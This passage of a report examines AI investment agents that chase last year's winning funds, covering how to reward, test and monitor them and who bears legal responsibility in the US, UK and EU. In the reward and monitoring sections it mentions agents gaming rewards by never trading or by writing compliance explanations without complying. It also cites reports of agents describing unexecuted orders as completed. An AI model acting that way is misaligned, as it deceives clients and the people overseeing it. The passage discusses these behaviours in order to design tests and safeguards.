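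Making approval easier makes clients more likely to follow both good and bad advice. D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that clients who must discuss and approve many trades separately can end up doing nothing, and that approving them with a single click helped some clients diversify. A single click would make it just as easy to accept twenty recent winners. Clients of the Indian broker authorized every trade the tool proposed, but their trading fees still rose.

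Agents should therefore ask for approval rarely. They could automatically make trades that bring the portfolio back to its target and ask the client to review only trades that depart from the policy. The notice should state the departure first, for example that the purchase would raise stocks from 66% to 90% of her savings. It could then add the stronger warning that worked in the experiment by Mercer, Palmiter and Taha. Winder and colleagues found that about 95% of the models' investment advice already included standard disclaimers, even the portfolios full of popular stocks.

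### What to reward an agent for

Developers and customers need some way to decide which agent is doing well, and recent profit is a poor one. In the earlier ranking of agents, skill (a standard deviation of 3 points) explained only about 4% of the variance in one year's results, and luck (15 points) explained the rest. Averaging over *T* years reduces the part due to luck:

share due to skill = 3² ÷ (3² + 15² ÷ *T*)

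After ten years the share is 29%, and it takes 25 years to reach 50%. Few models will be in service that long. Long-run results after costs are the right goal for the client, but they arrive too late to be the main signal for training or choosing an agent.

Adherence to the policy is much quicker to measure, because software can check every decision. In the LiveMACE trial, Zhao and colleagues ranked the models each day by their returns so far and by how well they had followed the rules. Pairs of models swapped places 19 times in the ranking by returns and 8 times in the ranking by rules. Although DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 finished with almost the same return, 5.77% and 5.74%, their scores for following the rules were 0.847 and 0.634. The rule-following score measures something the developer can improve, but the trial lasted only a month, and a stable score isn't necessarily a useful one.

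A sensible reward would rank policy breaches first, trading costs second and returns last. The developer would compare returns with those of the client's target allocation over both good and bad markets. The chasing agent would then lose points in the first year of the example for exceeding the stock limit, even if stocks kept rising.

Agents could also exploit this reward. An agent that never trades will pay no trading costs and might seem to follow every rule, so a missed rebalancing has to count as a breach. Another might learn to write convincing explanations of its compliance without complying, so developers should score explanations separately from trades, as Zhao and colleagues did. Finally, rewarding adherence doesn't correct a bad policy. If the client agreed to hold 90% in stocks at the top of a boom, an agent that follows the policy perfectly will keep her at 90%.

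### The client who insists on the winning fund

Suppose the client, who now has $118,000, reads about a technology fund that gained 40% last year and tells her agent to put $28,200 into it. The agent objects, and she replies that she understands and wants the fund anyway.

The agent has good reasons to obey her. It is her money, she will bear any loss, and she may be right about the fund. She can also buy it through another app, perhaps with more money and no limits. D'Acunto and colleagues note that people can be more willing to use an algorithm when they keep control, so an agent that refuses too often may lose the chance to help with the rest of her savings.

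However, she agreed to the policy partly to protect herself from decisions like this one, and obeying every new instruction would make that agreement useless. Her request may also rest on a factual mistake, in which case buying the fund won't get her the higher return she presumably wants.

The agent's response should depend on whether the user has an unusual preference or a mistaken belief. The agent could ask whether she would still want the fund if she expected it to earn no more than other technology funds from now on. If she says yes, perhaps because she works in the industry and enjoys following it, the agent should respect her preference. If she says no, she is relying on last year's return, and the agent should tell her plainly that it disagrees and why. It should not manipulate her or quietly buy something else.

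The size of the purchase matters too. If the fund lost half its value, a $28,200 holding would cost her $14,100, or about 12% of her portfolio. A $5,900 holding, which is 5% of her portfolio, would cost her $2,950, or 2.5%. A good policy could include an allowance of this size for investments she simply wants to own. The agent would then buy $5,900 of the fund at once, even if it disagreed with her.

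For the remaining $22,300, she would have to change the policy, and the change would take effect after a week. The delay gives her time to think or ask someone else, but leaves her in charge of her money. Some clients will give up good investments because of the delay, and others will wait the week and then lose money. A stricter design would protect more of the clients who would lose money, but only by letting a developer overrule adults about a legal investment whose future return nobody knows. If she still wants the fund after a week, and can afford to lose the money, the agent should buy it.

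## How can an agent be tested for return chasing?

A developer can test an agent before customers use it by randomly assigning past returns to funds and checking whether the agent tends to buy the funds with higher returns. Researchers have run similar tests, but apparently not this one. They have also measured how much AI advice depends on the client. Tests in which a client presses for last year's best-performing fund, and monitoring of real accounts for return chasing, are still mostly proposals.

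### Swapping the funds' histories

Suppose a developer gives an agent one client, aged 35 with $50,000 to invest, and five stock funds with invented names, equal fees and similar descriptions. The developer draws each fund's return over the past year from a formula:

past return = 7% + random shock

The shocks are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Next year's returns will follow the same formula with new shocks, so last year's returns predict nothing. The agent divides the money among the funds. The developer then draws new histories, changes nothing else, and repeats the request in a fresh session. After enough rounds, the developer estimates

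fund's weight = fund's usual weight + *b* × fund's past return + unexplained remainder

If *b* is 0.5, a fund whose past return is 20 percentage points higher gets 10 percentage points more of the client's money. The fund with the good year was chosen at random, so nothing else about it can explain the difference.

The developer can also convert the weights into the percentile score used for the Canadian advisers. The five funds, ranked by past return, are at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. An agent that gives them 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the money scores 60, the same as the average Canadian client. An agent that ignores past returns scores about 50.

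The formula lets testers know in advance how much weight an agent should give past returns. These returns have no momentum, whereas with real histories an agent that buys winners might be using momentum sensibly. If the prompt also explains how the returns arise, *b* should be zero.

The developer should run a second version without that explanation, since real customers' agents don't get one. An investor might then reasonably suspect that some funds are better than others. If she thinks that the funds' true average returns differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the share of last year's lead that she should expect to see again is

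1² ÷ (1² + 16²) = 0.4%

A fund's lead of 20 points would justify a forecast only 0.08 points higher. By the allocation formula in the previous section, a client with a risk aversion of 3 would put about one percentage point more of her money in that fund. An agent that moves 10 percentage points of her money is overreacting about tenfold.

An agent that never looks at the numbers would also pass, so a third version should use returns that do persist. A good agent would respond to past returns in that version and ignore them in the others. GPT-4o failed a forecasting test of this kind, giving the latest return nearly the same weight whether or not returns persisted.

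A test should measure an agent's purchases as well as its forecasts. In Zheng's experiment, irrelevant pictures influenced which investment the models chose but barely changed their probability estimates, so a test of forecasts alone would have missed the effect on their choices.

Testers also need to repeat each request, because models often give different answers to the same question. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) asked two older OpenAI models the same pension question 100 times each. The most common allocation came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

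Still, the test can be short. If an agent always uses the five weights above but ignores past returns, its score will vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 5 points. About 22 rounds would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 3 points. Testing an agent that puts everything in one fund would take about 700 rounds, because each round provides much less information about its preferences.

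### The closest test so far

In *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one characteristic of a stock at a time and recorded how models' rankings responded. They tested GPT-6 Astra and three versions of GPT-5.6 on unnamed Chinese stocks. In each of 24 months, they picked eight stocks and moved their momentum up or down by 20 percentile points. They did the same with a measure of cheapness. They collected three answers per model and condition, 864 in total.

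A 20-point change moved a stock's rank by 3.8 to 8.3 points on average, depending on the model and the characteristic. The models therefore respond to past returns even when everything else about the stock stays the same. But this isn't necessarily return chasing, because the momentum figures came from real stocks and could have contained useful information. The models also ranked stocks for the next month and had no client to advise.

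Models can select different stocks even when given identical inputs. In the study, two runs of GPT-6 Astra agreed on 94.6% of the stocks they selected, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The study also found weak evidence that reordering the list of stocks changed the returns of Luna's portfolios, so a swapped-history test should shuffle the order of the funds in every round.

### Why real funds spoil the test

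A model may have learned in training how a real fund or stock performed after the period covered by the test data. Suppose a developer tests an agent on data from the end of 2020 that includes a stock that had gained 40%. If the stock crashed in 2021, the agent might avoid it because the model learned about the crash, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the agent had resisted chasing returns. Similarly, if the stock rose again in 2021, the agent might buy it because of that second rise rather than the earlier gain.

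*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measured this kind of memory by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, the model put the probability of a rise at about 99.99%. Across the sample, its tendency to name a direction dropped almost to zero for dates after its training data ended.

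Newer models have memorized prices too. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, a value that could be due to chance.

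Hiding names and dates makes it harder for a model to recognize the stocks in a test. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models the disguised data from their trading trial and asked them to identify the stocks. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses in 10.2% of 200 cases, not far above random guessing. But Gao and colleagues warn that masking still leaves subtler traces, and a distinctive price history can on its own identify a company.

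Invented returns solve the problem completely, because the model has no later outcome to remember. However, models seem to buy some stocks because they are famous, and a test with invented funds can't measure that. A developer could attach false returns to real names, but the model might notice that the returns are wrong. The swapped-history test therefore can't rule out that an agent will buy whatever is in the news.

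### Does the advice depend on the client?

An agent that puts every client in the same index fund would pass the swapped-history test, even if one of them needs the money next month. So testers also need to check that the agent changes the portfolio when a client's circumstances change.

Ross and Lo did this in *One Size Fits None*, published in April 2026. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other characteristics varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 investment products. For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the recommended share from the client's characteristics, and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. Their concentration measure adds up the squared contributions:

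concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The contributions *s* sum to 1. If one characteristic contributes 80% and two others 10% each, concentration is 0.66. If all three contribute equally, it is 0.33. GPT-4o's stock recommendations had a concentration of 0.78.

Ross and Lo report that, across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. For stocks, the share ranged from 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 88.2% for GPT-4o. Income contributed very little. Risk tolerance should matter a good deal, and no one knows its correct share. But a client who likes risk and needs her money in two years should not get nearly the same portfolio as an equally risk-tolerant client who can wait thirty years.

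Ross and Lo note that investors overstate their risk tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. An agent that relies mainly on their answers about risk tolerance would then chase returns by buying more stocks after a good year, even if it ignored past returns itself.

In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much a changed answer to a risk question alters a model's investment advice. They used 800 real households from a US survey in which the same people answered the same risk question in 2007 and 2009. In the wider panel, 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven current models each household's 2007 finances twice, changing only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6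 to 4.2 points.

The average answer barely changed between the two interviews, despite the financial crisis, so most changes in individual answers were probably noise rather than a response to the market. An agent that rebuilds a portfolio around such an answer is still trading for no good reason. In a scripted test, the agent asked one clarifying question before giving advice. When the client then corrected her answer, the advice moved by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 33.5 without the question. The advice still changed when she confirmed that her attitude had changed.

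A developer could adapt this to return chasing by running each client twice, once as written and once with an added sentence saying that stocks have had an excellent year. The target allocation should stay the same, but it should change if the added sentence instead says that the client will retire ten years earlier. Testers should use requests written by many different people, since Blumberg reports that wording affects the quality of advice.

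### A client who keeps pressing

An agent may give good advice at first and abandon it when the client argues. The best evidence on investors comes from *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026), in which simulated investors consulted seven models about twelve investments, from an index fund to obvious frauds, in 3,360 conversations. Some investors sounded enthusiastic from the start and later pressed the model with claims such as having done their own research.

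The models reversed themselves and endorsed an investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations. No model endorsed a fraud at the start, whereas 13% to 14% of the answers from 1,201 people in the same advisory role did. After the first push, the strength of GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds fell by an average of 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while Claude's and Gemini's warnings became slightly stronger.

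These results are encouraging, but resisting fraud is easier than resisting return chasing. A promise of 40% a year with no risk is a clear sign of fraud, whereas a technology fund that gained 40% last year is legal and may do well again. The models differed more on investments that were risky but not fraudulent, such as a high-yield bond fund. Gemini's average warning score for these investments was 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude.

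A test for return chasing could use the same structure as a medical one. *MedPRESS* (2026) puts models through five fixed turns with a patient who holds an unsafe belief, and records how often the model agrees and at which turn it gives in. In a financial version, the client might first ask to put $10,000 into last year's best fund, then mention friends who made money, say she has done her research, complain that caution has cost her money before, and finally threaten to use another app.

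An agent can buy the fund and still pass the test, because the money is the client's and the policy in the previous section lets her have the fund after a week's wait. The agent fails if it starts to agree that last year's return makes the fund a better investment, or if it breaks the policy. Testers should therefore record the agent's forecast for the fund after every turn and any order it places.

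Testers should also run the same conversation about a fund that had an ordinary year. If the agent gives in equally often, it is just deferring to the client. If it gives in more often for the fund that did well, past returns are influencing it too. Another client should give a good reason for a change, such as an inheritance, so that an agent can't pass by refusing every request.

Testers need to use the current model because the severe results for older models may no longer apply. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which the newest models were less sycophantic than earlier ones.

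Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ShiJianBench*, built simulated investors to test how clients would behave after taking advice, which scripts don't show. They adjusted these investors to match the overall behavior of 7,199 real users of Chinese funds, then ran each through the market of 2021 to 2026 with and without an AI adviser. The best-scoring model, DeepSeek V4, scored 81 for the content of its advice, while a fixed set of personalized rules scored 56. But the rules scored slightly higher on investors' outcomes, 64.9 to 64.1, so advice can look much better without helping the client more.

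Gong and colleagues' simulator includes how strongly investors buy when markets rise, although they did not score return chasing. A tester could compare that response with and without the agent. The results would depend on how realistic the simulated investors are, and the researchers say their benchmark does not replace trials with real investors.

### Satisfied customers

Customer satisfaction can't replace these tests. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university and analyzed data from 60. Each participant played an investor with particular needs, discussed four stocks with an AI adviser, then ranked the stocks. The researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's.

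In one part of the study, 31 participants used two versions of the adviser, one extroverted and one conscientious. Participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.122 with the expert's after they talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9). Most of their other ratings did not differ significantly. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks.

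The sample was small, the model (Llama-3.1 8B) was weak even at the time, and the difference in guidance could be partly luck. But another part of the study had a similar result. Participants made better choices with an adviser that knew their preferences than with one that did not, yet rated the two about equally on nearly every question. An agent that talks enthusiastically about last year's best fund could easily get excellent reviews, so developers who choose between versions by customer ratings may choose one that chases returns.

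### Monitoring real accounts

Once an agent is trading, its broker can calculate the percentile rank of each purchased asset by its previous year's return. The broker should take the trades from its own records, since *FIDES-Live* (2026) points out that an agent can fail to execute an order and later describe it as completed. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) used such records to check 2,627 closed positions from four trading agents against their declared rules, though not for return chasing.

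The number of purchases needed depends on how large a shift the broker wants to detect. If purchases are independent and spread evenly over the percentiles, their standard deviation is about 28.9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* points with a 5% significance test, the broker needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 28.9² ÷ *d*²

A tester needs about 39 purchases to distinguish an average at the 63rd percentile, the Canadian advisers' score, from the neutral 50th, and about 730 to detect a shift of 3 points from neutral.

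Agents often buy several similar investments at once, which makes each purchase less informative. If they buy in batches of *m*, and the ranks within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the broker must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. For batches of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the sample must be 3.7 times as large.

| Average percentile | Independent purchases | Purchases in batches of ten |
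|---|---|---|
| 63 | 39 | about 140 |
| 60 | 66 | about 240 |
| 53 | about 730 | about 2,700 |

A large broker would collect 2,700 purchases quickly, but a thousand agents running on the same model and buying the same stock on the same morning provide little more information than one. Purchases in neighboring months also overlap, because their one-year histories share eleven months. The broker should spread the sample over many dates and different markets.

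As in the Canadian study, the neutral score isn't always 50, because some kinds of fund will have had a better year than others. A broker could estimate the neutral score by adapting a method Wang used to look for skill in later returns. Wang replaced each traded stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the results with the agent's. The broker would compare past returns instead. If the agent's purchases averaged the 63rd percentile and the random replacements the 61st, most of the lean toward past winners would come from the choice of sector.

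The broker should score rebalancing purchases separately because they usually go to whatever has lagged. An agent that rebalances $9,000 into bonds and spends $1,000 on last year's best stock might have a low average score, even though it chases returns whenever it has a choice. The broker should also set aside trades that customers specifically requested.

Turnover is simpler, since the broker can count it without a statistical test and compare it with what rebalancing requires. High turnover is a reason to look more closely at an agent, but an agent can also chase returns while hardly trading, for example by putting a client's savings in last year's best fund and leaving them there.

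The return gap matters most to clients but is the hardest measure to use. The ordinary gap includes the hindsight effect, so the broker should compare the returns on what the agent bought with those on the client's target allocation only over the period after each purchase. Even then, the results are noisy. In Wang's trial, an agent's yearly return, adjusted for its exposure to the market and to investment styles, typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. At that level of noise, reliably detecting a loss of 1.2 points a year in a single account would take about 280 years of data. Pooling accounts would shorten this, but only to the extent that they hold different investments.

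### Backtests and short live records

Developers often run the agent on past market data instead, which is called a backtest. A backtest gives them years of results in a few hours, but it can let the agent use information from after the date it is supposed to be trading on.

Backtest data can include information from the future. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with the 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade in 2026 when it used news matched by date and traded at the closing price. It lost 0.067% per trade when it could use each headline only after publication and traded at the next opening price.

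The choice of stocks can also bring information from the future into a test. The 56 large companies in Wang's trial returned 40.1% in 2020 when held in equal amounts, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund, because Wang had picked companies that are large today. Past winners are especially likely to look good in such a list because it omits those that later collapsed. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) recommends including every company that existed at the time, even those that later left the market.

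Preparing the test data carefully doesn't remove what the model memorized in training, as *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out. One remedy is to train a separate model for each year on text from before that year, as in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). But those models are small, so testing one provides little evidence about how an agent that runs on Claude or ChatGPT would behave.

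Live trading avoids these leaks, but each day happens only once, in one kind of market. In Wang's 2026 trial, the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 percentage points apart, but the gap between runs of the same model was 5.2 points, so a single run of each is weak evidence of which is better. Results also depend on the kind of market. Jeon and Lee (2026) found in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* that their system did well in volatile conditions but had less of an advantage in steadily rising markets.

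Backtests and live trials are more useful for checking what an agent bought and whether it obeyed its limits than for checking whether it made money. Even an unbroken record of profits wouldn't show whether an agent chases returns, since chasing can make money in a long boom.

### When the model changes

A passing result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. In Ross and Lo's study, risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the predictive weight in GPT-4o's stock recommendations and 55.3% in GPT-5.4's, although both models came from the same company. An update could improve an agent in one respect and make it worse in another, and the customer would probably see at most a new model name.

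Changes to the agent's tools or instructions can matter as much. In Ross and Lo's tests, the models searched the web for none of the clients when search was optional and for 99.9% when it was required. Requiring search cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash recommendations from 82.4% to 42.1%. A broker that adds a feed of popular stocks should therefore repeat the tests with the feed switched on.

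Comparing two versions of an agent through real trades is slow. To detect a 3-point difference in their average percentile scores, a broker would need about 1,450 independent purchases from each, and the market might change while it collects them. With the swapped-history test, a developer can give the old and new versions the same clients and histories on the same day, before the new one handles any money. The developer should also include some new histories each time, in case the new model's training data contains earlier ones.

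## Who is responsible when a customer's own AI agent trades, and which rules would help?

In the US, responsibility depends mostly on who supplies the agent. A registered broker or investment adviser that offers one owes its customers the usual duties when the agent makes a recommendation. If a customer connects an outside agent to her brokerage account, probably no one who accepts those duties has made a recommendation, so she bears the losses. The company behind the outside agent may meet the legal definition of an investment adviser, but no court or regulator seems to have decided whether it does.

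The word "agent" is a little misleading. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else and owes them loyalty. Software can't owe duties or pay compensation, so a customer needs a person or company to complain about. Suppose an AI agent puts $10,000 of a customer's savings into a technology fund because the fund gained 40% last year, and the fund then loses half its value. Her chance of recovering any of the $5,000 loss depends on how the agent came to be trading for her.

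### A registered firm offers the agent

US law defines an investment adviser as a person or firm in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation, and a broker as one in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. Both definitions can cover a firm that works through software, and robo-advisers have registered as investment advisers for years. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise, says that blaming generative AI is not a defense.

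To decide whether a message is a recommendation, US regulators ask whether a customer could reasonably take it as a call to action on a particular security. The more a firm tailors the message to her, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. An agent that picks the technology fund for her and asks her to approve the purchase easily meets that test.

If the agent buys the fund without asking, it probably wouldn't help the firm to argue that she had no decision to make and so it recommended nothing. The SEC regards a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account as an investment adviser, so the firm would owe her a fiduciary duty even without a recommendation.

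Debevoise also expects trouble for firms that can't explain an agent's choices, because these firms must be able to show how a recommendation compares with reasonable alternatives. That would make some return chasing easier to challenge, but a firm could still document a careful comparison that ranked funds by last year's return, just as a human adviser could.

The firms with the clearest duties seem to give their agents the least freedom. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that could analyze clients' investments and suggest strategies but not make portfolio decisions.

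Robinhood's in-app agents are a harder case. Robinhood supplies the app, the tools and a choice of models, and it advertises agents ready to scan the market and trade. But on the same page, it describes agentic trading as connecting "a third-party AI agent" to a dedicated account. If a customer tells the in-app agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls by 2%, Robinhood is just carrying out an order. But if she asks for promising companies and the agent names three, this looks much more like a recommendation from Robinhood, even though another company built the model. Passing on stock picks from an outside research firm can also count as a recommendation by the broker.

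### The customer connects an outside agent

Brokers allow outside AI agents in self-directed accounts, where the law treats the customer, not the broker, as making the decisions. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders they place.

If that description is accurate, Regulation Best Interest probably doesn't apply to the purchase of the technology fund, because the broker recommended neither the fund nor the agent. Robinhood had no duty to ask whether the fund suited her.

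The disclaimer wouldn't protect a broker that had in fact made a recommendation, because US securities law voids any agreement in which a customer waives a firm's legal duties. A broker that promoted one outside agent to customers as a good stock picker would risk losing that protection. Brokers must also seek the best reasonably available price for every order and watch for market manipulation, whether a person or a program sent the order. These duties help protect her from getting a bad price on the fund, but they don't stop her agent from buying it for a bad reason.

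That leaves the agent's developer. Suppose the customer pays $20 a month for a general assistant that writes her emails and also picks her stocks. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include almost any economic benefit, and they have treated a firm as in the business of advice if it gives specific investment advice more than rarely. By those standards, a company whose assistant chooses stocks every day for paying subscribers looks a lot like an investment adviser.

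The developer could reply that it sells a general tool, doesn't present itself as an adviser, and had no part in the customer's instruction to trade. This defense is reasonable for the developers of ChatGPT or Claude, but poor for a company that sells a specialist trading agent. Debevoise thinks a developer could have to register as an adviser if its tool generates investment advice, and could count as a broker if it designs or sells a tool to place trades for others.

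### A chatbot advises and the user trades

If she asks a chatbot about the fund and then places the order herself, the broker again has recommended nothing and may not know she used a chatbot. The chatbot has given advice in the ordinary sense, but its supplier has another legal argument.

The definition of an investment adviser excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and magazines with a general circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave all their subscribers the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that lists popular technology funds for anyone who asks does something similar. But if a customer has told it her age, savings and retirement date, and it tells her to put $10,000 in one fund, the advice is personal. The exclusion therefore protects chatbot companies least when they give tailored advice, the kind that would help her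 more than a generic list.

The case for imposing an adviser's full duties is weaker for an agent that only recommends trades than for one that makes them, because the customer can reconsider before she places the order.

### What American officials have said

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to identify conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior, and to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule wouldn't have applied to most return chasing by customers' own agents, because it addressed conflicts of interest rather than bad forecasts and covered only registered firms.

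In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. A broker that builds its own agent is therefore responsible for its outcomes. For an outside agent, elmerdata.ai (2026) asks who deployed it in a personal blog post, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* The broker provided the account, the developer provided the model, and the customer connected the two.

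Eight House Democrats had put a similar question to Atkins on 23 June, in a letter containing 13 questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, when an agent's developer must register, and whether Congress needs to act. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal. They requested answers by 31 July, but elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August. The lack of a public reply may mean little, because agencies often answer such letters late or in private and the signatories belong to the minority party.

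Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that in February Brian Daly, the head of the SEC's investment management division, said it was an open question whether AI tools count as marketing or investment advice, or require registration. FindKnowDo's *SEC Division Director Proposes AI-Powered Disclosure, Invites Industry Collaboration* reports that he called such problems "solvable" and wanted the industry to engage with them instead of waiting for slow regulation.

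By October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That is sensible advice for an adviser deciding how to supervise its own staff. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that the SEC is asking firms about this supervision. But an advisory firm can't decide for itself whether the developer of its client's chatbot is also an adviser.

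FINRA has no authority over AI developers that are not its members. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, states that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The chapter lists risks specific to agents, such as acting beyond the user's intended authority, and warns that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. That warning is the closest any of these bodies comes to describing an agent that learned to buy recent winners because its developer rewarded short-term profit.

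However, FINRA only suggests controls that firms "may wish to consider". In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists trade-executing agents among the types FINRA's members are exploring, and adds that the publication creates no new requirements. Saurack wrote that, as of July, FINRA had not started formal rulemaking on AI.

### The UK and the EU

The UK's FCA has also chosen to rely on existing rules, chiefly the Consumer Duty and the personal accountability of senior managers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized this as a wait-and-see approach and asked for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. The same month, the FCA launched the Mills Review to examine how AI could change retail finance in the longer term, including agents that act for consumers.

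The Consumer Duty applies only to firms that the FCA authorizes, so it doesn't cover most developers of general assistants, but general consumer law does. The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents in March 2026 which, according to Saurack, reinforces obligations on transparency, human oversight and compliance by design. A company that misrepresented its agent's trading record could break consumer law, but it probably would not do so if its agent mistakenly overrated last year's best fund.

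In the EU, firms need authorization to give personal investment advice or to manage a client's portfolio at their own discretion. European regulators have long treated copy-trading services as portfolio management when they repeat another trader's orders without any action by the client. By the same logic, a firm that offers an AI agent able to trade without approval is managing a portfolio and must check that its trades are suitable. It's less clear who manages the portfolio when a client connects her own assistant.

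In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a statement on AI in retail investing. ESMA said a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, including when staff use outside tools such as ChatGPT. In 2025, it also warned retail investors about relying on public AI tools.

The EU's AI Act adds little protection. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. It also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but a customer who has connected an agent to her account already knows this.

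### Are the existing rules enough?

Officials who favor existing rules have a good argument that a rule written for the agents of 2026 might not fit those of 2028. At an SEC roundtable in March 2025, Commissioner Peirce (2025) asked how the agency could keep any AI guidance from quickly becoming outdated and avoid letting the worst cases of misuse define its rules. Atkins gives the example of electronic trading systems in the 1990s, which the SEC allowed to develop for several years before writing a framework for them.

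Existing rules already bind any registered firm that offers an agent, and the SEC could apply the definition of an adviser to developers without a new law. Atkins wants the SEC to reconsider how its definition of a broker applies to crypto trading software, so the agency is at least willing to revisit such questions.

But applying old rules to new products takes enforcement, and the SEC has been doing less of it. The agency brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Its enforcement leaders reject case counts as a measure of success, and the total doesn't show how many cases concerned investment advice. Still, a legal theory that would make some of the world's largest technology companies register as investment advisers will have little effect unless a regulator is willing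 to pursue it.

The larger weakness is that even if every developer registered, this might not prevent return chasing. Developers would owe the same duties as the sincere adviser in the earlier example, and he probably met them when he recommended last year's best fund.

### A best-interest duty for agent providers

The law could give developers an adviser's duties. Senator Warner wrote to the Treasury Secretary that AI agents should owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, "like that of other fiduciaries" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand and Develop Rules Around Agentic AI*, 2026). Since software can't owe a duty, the law would have to impose it on a company.

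A duty of loyalty would mainly address conflicts of interest, such as a developer earning money from each trade or accepting payment to feature certain funds. It might also limit pandering, since a company that makes its agent more agreeable to keep subscribers is arguably putting its own interest ahead of the customer's. The duty would not correct a biased forecast, however.

The duty of care could be more effective for AI agents than it has been for human advisers. A regulator can rarely prove that a human adviser relied on last year's return, because it can't ask him the same question a hundred times with different figures, as it can with an AI agent. If the agent buys whichever fund was randomly assigned the best past returns, the developer will find it hard to claim a reasonable basis for those purchases. To run this test, the regulator would need the original instructions, data and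 version of the model. Yet Saurack notes that neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether AI prompts and outputs are records that brokers must keep, and for an outside agent, the developer holds many of them. Requiring companies to keep these records would be cheap and would make every other option easier to enforce.

The main objection is that developers might stop their assistants from discussing investments at all. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Markets*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Hauptman (2024) expects that AI may lower costs and widen access to better products, despite its risks. Simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues also suggested that most people would gain from following a chatbot's advice, largely because it would get them to save and own diversified funds.

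Suppose 100 savers with $10,000 each use a free assistant. Ten of them would otherwise have kept their money in cash at 2%, and the assistant persuades them to buy a diversified portfolio that earns 5% on average. Together they gain $3,000 a year, though they also take more risk. If return chasing costs the other 90 savers 0.1% a year, they lose $900 in total, but at 1.2% they lose $10,800. A rule that ended both the advice and the return chasing would do harm in the first case and good in the second, though some of the 90 would still chase returns without the assistant.

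This is a reason to match the duty to what the product does. The full duty should apply to any agent that trades at its own discretion, whoever supplies it, but not to a chatbot that explains index funds to a saver with all her money in cash.

### Compulsory testing

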